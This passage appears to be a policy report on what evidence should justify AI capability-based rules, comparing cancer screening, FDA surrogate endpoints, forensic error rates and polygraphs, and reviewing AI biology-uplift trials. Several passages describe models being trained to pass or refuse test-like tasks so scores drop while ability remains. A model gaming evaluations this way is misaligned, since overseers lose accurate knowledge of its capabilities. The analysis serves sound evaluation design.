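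The benefit also took a long time to appear. Universimed's *Long-Term Outcomes from a Landmark Prostate Cancer Screening Trial* reports that screening had prevented 7 deaths per 10,000 men after nine years and 22 per 10,000 after 23 years. An evaluation at nine years would have found only about a third of the benefit seen at 23 years.

The third trial, NHS-Galleri, evaluated Galleri, a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers in fragments of DNA. More than 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77 gave blood three times over two years, and researchers used the test on one randomly chosen group. They hoped to reduce the combined number of stage 3 and stage 4 diagnoses across 12 cancers, but the rate was 3% higher with the test than without it, according to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). The confidence interval ran from 8% lower to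 14% higher.

The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that screening detected 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the control group. Including cancers found in other ways, the totals were 3,637 and 3,400. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 650 of the 883 extra cancers found by screening would have been found during the trial anyway. The other 237 or so may include some that would have been found later and some that never would have been.

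Diagnoses at stage 4, the most advanced, fell by 14% across the 12 cancers, and by 26% in the third year of testing. This is encouraging, because a patient whose cancer is caught at stage 3 instead of stage 4 may well benefit, even though the combined count for the two stages stays the same. But reducing stage 4 diagnoses was a secondary goal, and a trial with several goals has several chances to produce a good result by luck. The researchers will look at deaths in a few years' time.

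Mogensen reports in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle* that in another study, of more than 35,000 people, about 60% of those with a positive Galleri result later received a cancer diagnosis. That rate is impressive for a rare condition, but it doesn't show that anyone lives longer. In September 2026, a panel advising the FDA agreed unanimously that Galleri was safe but voted only six to four that it was effective. The FDA's advisers had disagreed in 2023 over whether trials of such tests must aim to show fewer cancer deaths.

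### Indirect measures in drug law

An earlier stage at diagnosis is an indirect measure of what patients want, which is to live longer or feel better. Drug regulators call this kind of measure a surrogate endpoint. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* sorts surrogates by how much evidence supports them.

| Grade | Evidence that it predicts benefit | What it can support |
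|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | Further research |
| Reasonably likely | Strong biological or epidemiological reasons, but too few clinical data | Accelerated approval |
| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical data | Ordinary approval |

Blood pressure is a validated surrogate for stroke. Many trials of different drugs found that lowering blood pressure also reduced strokes, so a company can test a new blood-pressure drug without waiting to see whether patients have strokes. The FDA relied on surrogates for 45% of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012.

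Surrogate endpoints are also validated for a particular use. In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA warns that a surrogate suitable for one drug programme may not suit another in a different clinical setting. If later trials of a drug with accelerated approval fail to show the expected benefit, the agency stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

### How a plausible surrogate killed patients

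After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to prevent sudden deaths. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for them, according to the NIH, the US medical research agency, and many thought the drugs so obviously worked that a trial would be unethical.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose extra heartbeats could be suppressed with drugs and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

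Extra heartbeats predicted death, but it was a mistake to assume that a drug that removed them would also remove the danger. To validate a surrogate, researchers have to show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, not just that the surrogate and the outcome are correlated.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake when a developer modifies a flagged model and tests it again. Even if scores on the network test predict break-ins fairly well across many models, a developer could lower its model's score by training it to refuse any task that looks like the test. Hackers who worded their requests differently might still get as much help as before. So evidence that scores predict harm supports using the test to flag models, but a regulator needs further evidence before it lifts a restriction because a score has dropped.

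Doctors may also have applied CAST's findings too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the findings from certain heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct data.

### Approve now, confirm later

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug before its surrogate has been validated. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency must also consider how severe and common the disease is and whether other treatments exist. It can therefore accept more uncertainty when waiting would harm patients more.

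The FDA can require the company to run a study to confirm the benefit, and must publish its reasons if it doesn't require one. It must set the conditions for a required study by the date of approval, and these can include the number of patients and a target completion date. It can also require the study to be under way before approval. If the study doesn't confirm the benefit, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The company still gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

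These powers are partly a response to slow withdrawals. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, but a later trial found no benefit. Withdrawing the approval took more than four times as long as the 207-day review that led to it, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023.

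*Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, summarizes published studies suggesting that roughly 50% to 64% of accelerated approvals eventually become full approvals and 5% to 23% are withdrawn. Many drugs stay on the market for years while nobody knows whether they work.

### What an AI rule can borrow

An accurate test can still trigger a useless policy, as in the kindergarten example. If a rule requires evaluators to report error rates but doesn't require anyone to check that the resulting safeguards prevent harm, it leaves out most of what Wilson and Jungner asked for.

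Accelerated approval suggests that a law can also allow action on weaker evidence if the action is provisional and someone must confirm the evidence by a deadline. For AI, this could mean a short delay that lapses unless further tests support it. The incentives might be better than in medicine. A company with an accelerated approval is already selling its drug, so it has little reason to hurry a study that could end the sales. A developer with a model on hold would want the study finished quickly. It would also want the results to end the delay, so someone else should run the study.

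A provisional release is riskier, because the FDA can order a drug off the market but nobody can take back a downloaded model.

The comparison with medicine fails mainly because there are too few AI models to run a similar trial. CAST needed about 1,500 patients to show that the drugs it tested more than doubled the death rate. Suppose each dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and a safeguard would cut that to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 dangerous models with the safeguard and another 435 without it. Yet the earlier forecast puts the number of models above the EU's compute threshold, most of them presumably safe, at 306 or fewer by the end of 2028. Even with enough models, the trial would require developers to release dangerous ones without the safeguard, which no sensible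 regulator would allow.

Medical researchers also have more time than AI evaluators. A PSA test still measures the protein it measured in 1993, so doctors today can use the results of a trial that took 23 years.

Researchers can randomise people instead of models. For example, a developer could apply a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts and count how many attempts at fraud succeed in each half. With millions of accounts, even a small effect would show up. But a regulator who used the result to judge protection against catastrophes would be treating fraud as a surrogate for them, and a safeguard that stops petty criminals may not stop people with more skill and patience.

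## What must forensic evidence show?

American courts can admit forensic evidence without knowing how often the method behind it is wrong. Federal judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible, but the law doesn't set a maximum. In 2016, scientists advising the President found that some methods courts had accepted for decades had never been properly tested.

Forensic science is still useful to an AI regulator because its researchers can measure accuracy without waiting for an outcome. A cancer trial takes years to count deaths, but a researcher who collects fingerprints from known people can see at once whether an examiner matches them correctly. The same kind of test could show how well AI evaluators detect an ability, though not how often that ability leads to harm.

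### What a federal judge has to decide

For most of the twentieth century, American courts asked mainly whether experts in a field accepted a method. That standard came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which excluded evidence from an early lie detector. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine reliability themselves. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) list the factors the Court suggested: whether anyone has tested the method or could, peer review, the known or potential error rate, standards for using the method, and general acceptance. No single factor is decisive, and the notes describe excluding expert testimony as the exception.

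Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. Under the version in force since December 2023, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the testimony meets these conditions, not how often the method must be right. The rule sets no minimum accuracy for the method. A judge can admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other and let the jury choose between them.

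Judges can also exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. For example, a judge might exclude an opinion that a model would break into well-defended companies if the expert based it on seeing the model take over an undefended simulated network.

An AI regulator would not automatically have to meet this standard. American agencies generally don't have to follow the Federal Rules of Evidence in their own proceedings, and a court reviewing an agency's order usually asks whether the agency had a reasonable basis for it.

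### Can the method work, and did it work this time?

The 2016 review, by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), covered methods of comparing features, such as matching a crime-scene print to a suspect's finger. It distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case was capable of using it well, did so, and reported the result without exaggeration.

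The network test could have the first kind of validity without the second. It might reliably separate skilled models from unskilled ones in studies, then produce a wrong result for a new model because the evaluators gave that model a broken tool or too little time.

Many comparison methods depend on an examiner's judgement. According to PCAST, researchers can find out how reliable such a method is only by measuring how often examiners get the right answer. PCAST called for black-box studies, in which examiners judge samples whose true source only the researchers know. The researchers score the answers without needing to understand how the examiners reached them.

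According to slides on the review posted by the Department of Justice, two methods had clear empirical tests, one had a single properly designed test, and three had none. The range of cases in which a seventh method was reliable was still an open question.

### How often do fingerprint examiners get it wrong?

Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin, JoAnn Buscaglia and Maria Antonia Roberts published the best-known black-box study in 2011. They gave each of 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. To make the task hard, they searched an FBI database for similar-looking prints from different people. The table shows the answers for prints that examiners judged clear enough to identify someone.

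| True source | Same source | Different source | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 3,663 | 450 | 1,856 | 5,969 |
| Different fingers | 6 | 3,622 | 455 | 4,083 |

The false-positive rate was 0.1% and the false-negative rate was 7.5%. An examiner was about 420 times more likely to declare a match when the prints came from the same finger than when they didn't. This likelihood ratio is only 9 for a flag from the imaginary AI test.

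Six errors are too few to estimate the false-match rate precisely. Leaving out inconclusive answers, PCAST calculated one false match in 604 and used the upper end of the confidence interval, one in 306. A second study, by the Miami-Dade police, found 42 false matches among 995 conclusive answers, with an upper end of one in 18. The Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* reports PCAST's view that these upper figures would surprise many jurors.

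In the Miami-Dade study, 35 of the 42 false matches may have been clerical mistakes. Excluding them lowers the false match rate from 4.2% to about 0.7%. PCAST objected to removing errors after the fact, which is reasonable because a clerical mistake can also send an innocent person to prison.

Five of Ulery's 169 examiners made all six false matches, so an average error rate can hide large differences between examiners. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that an independent second check would have caught these errors. But in real cases the second examiner often knows the first one's answer. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a print from the Madrid train bombings, and examiners who knew of the match confirmed it. Ulery's examiners also knew they were taking part in a study, so their usual error rate could be higher.

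### Why bite marks failed

Courts had also accepted bite-mark comparison for decades. PCAST found it "far from meeting" the standards for foundational validity (CSIDDS, *PCAST report raises questions about validity of forensic sciences in criminal courts*, 2016). Examiners couldn't identify with reasonable accuracy whose teeth had made a mark, or even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

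Iain Pretty and Adam Freeman showed photographs of 100 injuries to 39 certified bite-mark examiners. They first asked whether each photograph contained enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite. All 39 gave the same answer for only four photographs.

Experienced examiners testified confidently about both fingerprints and bite marks, and only testing showed how much the two methods differed in reliability. AI evaluators could start by checking whether independent evaluators agree, a simpler check that bite-mark examiners failed. If two competent teams test the same model separately and often disagree about whether it crosses a threshold, the test isn't ready to trigger binding policy. This check doesn't require knowing the model's true abilities.

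### What to do with "inconclusive"

Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers, and the choice can greatly change an error rate. In a 2014 Ames Laboratory study, 218 firearms examiners judged whether cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns, they made 22 false matches and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The error rate is about 1% if inconclusive answers count as correct and about 35% if they count as errors.

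| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False-positive rate, fingerprints | False-positive rate, firearms |
|---|---|---|
| Count as acceptable | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Leave out | 0.17% | 1.5% |
| Count as errors | 11% | 35% |

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argue that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake, because some samples contain enough information for a definite answer. An examiner who knows about the study can also avoid errors by answering "inconclusive" whenever a comparison looks hard. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler reply that such an answer is neither correct nor incorrect, since the examiner hasn't said whether the samples match. Counting every inconclusive answer as a false match seems too harsh, because an inconclusive result isn't grounds for sending anyone to prison.

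Publishing the full table avoids much of the dispute, because readers can then calculate how strongly each answer supports a match or a non-match. In the firearms study, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 34% of different-gun pairs but only 1% of same-gun pairs, so the answer was strong evidence of different guns. In the fingerprint study, they gave that answer for 31% of same-finger pairs and 11% of different-finger pairs, so it was weak evidence of the same finger.

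AI evaluation runs can be inconclusive too, for example when the software crashes, the model refuses a task or the evaluators run out of time. If a developer leaves out all those runs, a regulator can't tell how much they would have changed the result.

### The fight over PCAST

Before the report came out, the National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the courts' role in deciding what evidence to admit. PCAST replied that it was addressing only scientific validity and that admissibility was for judges. It found only one appropriately designed study of firearms analysis, so it judged that the method fell short of foundational validity. But as the National Association of Attorneys General notes, PCAST left the decision on admitting such evidence to the courts.

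The FBI complained that PCAST had overlooked published research. PCAST asked for the missing studies, and the Justice Department said it had none to add. In 2021 the department made a better argument, that more than one kind of study can establish validity. For example, if a method relies on measurements, researchers may be able to check each step separately. But if it depends on an examiner's judgement, it is hard to see what could replace checking the examiner's answers.

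Examiners also argue, correctly, that a study's average is weak evidence of how a trained person working carefully will perform on a particular case. For this reason, PCAST also asked for evidence of validity as applied. Experience alone can't supply that evidence, because examiners rarely learn the true answer in their casework.

Researchers could meet PCAST's demand for more studies. Keith Monson, Erich Smith and Eugene Peters published a larger firearms study in 2023, with 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons. They estimated false-positive rates at below 1%, though the dispute over inconclusive answers applies to their study too.

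The PCAST report had less influence on the law. After it came out, Daniel Capra, who drafts proposals for the federal committee on evidence rules, proposed a rule requiring empirical studies to show that a forensic method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use. The committee rejected it, Capra writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Judicature, 2024), partly because it overlapped with Rule 702 and singled out forensic experts.

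Capra then proposed banning experts from overstating their conclusions, and the Justice Department opposed that as well. The eventual compromise was the small change to Rule 702 about the application of methods. Under the accompanying note, forensic experts should not claim certainty if their method is subjective, and judges should get an estimate of the error rate "where possible". The law therefore still doesn't firmly require forensic examiners to produce an estimate, and Capra observes that most courts have kept to their old precedents.

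### Evidence from machines

The same committee has been considering how courts should treat AI output. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not apply when a non-expert presents the output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule directly prevents.

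A proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's standards to such "machine-generated" evidence. After public comments, the advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* mentions a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was needed.

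Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that, as of May, any version of Rule 707 was already more than three years from taking effect.

The revised draft is still a useful guide to what an AI evaluation might have to show. Under its accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and whether others could reproduce its output. A system that nobody can explain would usually fail, but Furman makes an exception, based on the same reasoning as black-box studies, for one whose validation studies show a low error rate.

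### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave a well-known example of the effect of a low base rate in its 2003 review of the polygraph, or lie detector. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph that would rank a spy as more suspicious than an innocent employee 90% of the time. The figure for the credit score in the German study was 68% on the equivalent task.

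| Cut-off | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent employees flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High, to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the low cut-off, investigators would have to look into about 200 innocent people for each spy they caught, while the high one would miss eight of the ten spies. The high cut-off is better than not testing only if missing a spy is at least 20 times as bad as flagging an innocent employee. Lowering the cut-off catches six more spies but flags 1,559 more innocent people, so it is worthwhile only if missing a spy is at least about 260 times as bad. Those extra flags might be justified if each led to a short interview, but they would be hard to justify if each ended a career.

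The council had other reasons besides the arithmetic for advising federal agencies not to rely on the polygraph to screen employees. The assumed accuracy was probably too high, because most studies had tested people about a specific event, such as a staged theft, whereas a screening examiner doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Spies could also learn to beat the test, and agencies that trusted a passing result might relax their other precautions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while spying.

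A larger share of an AI regulator's flags would probably be correct, because dangerous models are likely to be more common among frontier models than spies are among employees. If 5% of frontier models were dangerous, about 21% of those flagged at the low cut-off would be dangerous. A passing result could still create a false sense of security, especially if developers could train a model to pass.

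### What can AI evaluators copy?

Black-box studies are probably the most useful thing to copy from forensics. An independent laboratory could prepare 60 models, train 30 of them to break into a certain kind of network, and send all 60 to the evaluators under neutral names. The evaluators would report which models had the skill. The 30 trained models would also serve as positive controls, cases known to have the property the test should detect.

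If the evaluators caught all 30, the laboratory should not report a miss rate of zero. The 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of models that have the skill, the evaluators would have to catch 299 out of 299. That calculation assumes the models are independent, and 299 variants of one original model would be much weaker evidence than 299 different models. A skill that researchers trained into a model on purpose may also be easier to find than one that emerged by accident.

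Evaluators may take more care if they know someone is checking their work, so the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work. A regulator could similarly slip a model with known abilities into an evaluator's queue occasionally. This would test validity as applied, including whether the staff set up the tools correctly and reported what they found.

A blind test like the one Ulery's team ran provides weaker support for an AI evaluation than for fingerprint examination. The team measured how well examiners could tell whether two prints came from the same finger, which is what a court needs to know. A regulator needs to know whether releasing a model will lead to harm, and a blind test doesn't measure that.

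Courts can also weigh a forensic match against other evidence. Mayfield's passport had expired, and investigators had no record of him travelling to Spain. Suppose these facts put the odds that he left the print at 1 to 10,000. A match with a likelihood ratio of 420 would still leave odds of about 24 to 1 that the print was someone else's. A jury can make that kind of adjustment, at least roughly, and a defence lawyer can question the examiner.

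An automatic trigger can't take other evidence into account. If a rule blocks every model that takes over 30 machines, the score alone has to justify the block. In the earlier example with invented costs, stopping a release required a likelihood ratio above 21, so a flag with a ratio of 9 wasn't enough. If a regulator could also consider independent evidence with a ratio of 3, perhaps a report of the model breaking into a real system, the combined ratio would be 27, which is high enough to justify stopping the release.

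Giving officials that discretion makes decisions slower and harder for developers to predict, and it gives a company with good lawyers more chances to argue its way out. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a blocked release than for a reporting duty, where a mistake does little harm and an automatic rule saves time.

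## What do biological capability evaluations predict?

AI developers already use biology evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. These evaluations are good evidence of how much a model can help with tasks on paper, such as planning an experiment, but much weaker evidence of how much it can help in a laboratory. In the largest trial so far, novices with the best models of mid-2025 finished the main laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, though some of those models had beaten most experts on written tests. Nobody has tested how success in a laboratory relates to actual harm.

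### From a test score to harm

A regulator who treats a high score as a sign of danger is making three inferences. The first is that a model that answers biology questions well can help someone plan laboratory work. The second is that this person is then more likely to succeed at the bench, and the third is that more success at the bench means more harm. For one person trying to make a weapon,

chance of harm = P(workable plan) × P(success at the bench, given a plan) × P(harm, given success).

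Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try to cause biological harm without AI. Twenty write a workable plan, one of those 20 (5%) succeeds in the laboratory, and a success leads to harm half the time, so the chance of harm is 0.5% per person. If AI raises the number of workable plans to 60 and nothing else changes, the chance triples to 1.5%. But the 40 extra planners couldn't write a plan without AI, so they are probably worse in the laboratory too. If only 1% of them succeed in the laboratory, the chance of harm rises to 0.7%.

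The result also depends on who is trying to build the weapon. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares expertise, money, materials and equipment to rungs on a ladder. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs and a lone novice with few, so the same model can bring the laboratory within reach of a weapon and leave the novice far from one.

### How do models score on written tests?

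AI models already outscore human experts on some biology tests. In testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), biologists with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% on more than 280 open-ended questions. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best were scoring up to 60% higher than the experts, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

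Luca Righetti, who wrote METR's article, points out that these tests were more useful when models did worse than experts, because a company could then cite a low score as evidence that its model wasn't dangerous. If every frontier model now beats the experts, whether or not it is dangerous, then beating them has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a regulator can't use the result to tell which models are dangerous.

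Written questions are also tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, partly because older tests use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments.

A low score can also mislead, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and someone who gets around the refusal could then use that ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology work done on a computer, marks results as low-confidence for some models that refused at least half of the tasks.

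### Do the scores carry over to people?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested biology novices on difficult problems that they solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were each given either AI models or only the internet, and typically worked on a single longer task.

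Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a little more than threefold. The headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate" (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

However, the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. AI also made no clear difference on one long virology task, where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper had already given participants much of the help AI would have provided. The task had other flaws, including a missing section of the instructions, but the result is consistent with part of AI's benefit coming from finding the right source.

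AISI tested the next step, writing a laboratory protocol. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI grades AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale and has confirmed that selected ones work in a laboratory. This checks the scale against an outcome, but testing only selected protocols can't show how often the scale is wrong, because some protocols graded as infeasible might have worked.

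### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

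Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA, together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

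The preregistered main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI access did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

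- In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant.
- The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner. None of the other tasks showed a significant difference in success or speed.
- The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had got that far.
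- An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing how few people finished, estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect". Because the range extends to 2.62, that conclusion holds only if "large" means an effect above 2.62.

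Zhang's novices had used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. So models that more than tripled novices' scores on computer-based tests had no clear effect on whether novices could finish the work in a laboratory. Before the results came out, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, and the predicted gap of 15 percentage points didn't appear. Evidently, people who infer laboratory success from test scores can be wrong by a lot.

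### Was it bad advice or lack of skill?

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge fully explained the result, better models might not help novices much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, where people first choose materials and a method, which they can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Only 29 people used both the right materials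 and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

So about half of the 60 people who requested materials had failed before their manual skill mattered, often after wrong advice from a model. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so the trial's result may be out of date.

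It also suggests why the written tests were misleading. Experts write the questions in precise terms and include the relevant details. A novice may leave out an important detail and then not notice that the answer is wrong.

### What other trials found

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a laboratory attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues also found the task too easy, since most people without AI managed it with some help from staff, which left little room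 for AI to improve the result. The task in Hong's trial was too hard, and hardly anyone finished it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger planning study, in which Amazon asked people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some planned with a model from the start. Others planned without one, and some of those returned the next day to revise their plans with a model's help. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

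Plans made with AI sometimes earned the same ratings as an expert's instructions, but Amazon confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. A model can give expert-level instructions and still add little if people can find equally good ones elsewhere. A trigger based on the quality of a model's answers wouldn't account for what people can do without the model, so an uplift trial needs a group without AI.

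| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Best of mid-2025 | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Three days in a laboratory | 3 of 5 succeeded first time, against 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Best of mid-2025 | Problems on a computer | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% |
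| AISI | Non-experts | Frontier models | Writing a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited training | Models before release | Planning an attack | No confirmed improvement for biological attacks |

AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It hasn't published the figures. In Hong's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

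### Why the null result doesn't settle the matter

Hong's trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI on a task that so few people could finish. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The participants were also new to the tools. They had four hours of training with AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A determined attacker could practise for months, or use software that someone else had built on top of the model.

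*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

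The work in the trial may have been easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. So the completion rates may overestimate what novices could do alone, even if the trial underestimates how much AI helps them.

To measure how well written scores predict laboratory success, researchers would need to repeat the trial with models whose scores differ. Hong's participants could switch freely among the leading models, so the trial provides roughly one data point, in which high scores came with little visible benefit. Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months to check the written tests that companies run on each model in between. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading written tests did, but it took four people more than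 a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### From the laboratory to an outbreak

The last inference rests on forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of Hong's trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's actual results and each other's estimates, but this agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

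Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong's cell culture results partly support this, because more than half of the novices without AI managed a task the researchers had expected to be hard. Very few finished all the core tasks, though, and an attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid getting caught.

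### How did developers decide?

Developers had to act before better evidence was available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's own trials had shown a notable benefit for novices planning how to acquire such weapons, which contributed to the decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for similar reasons.

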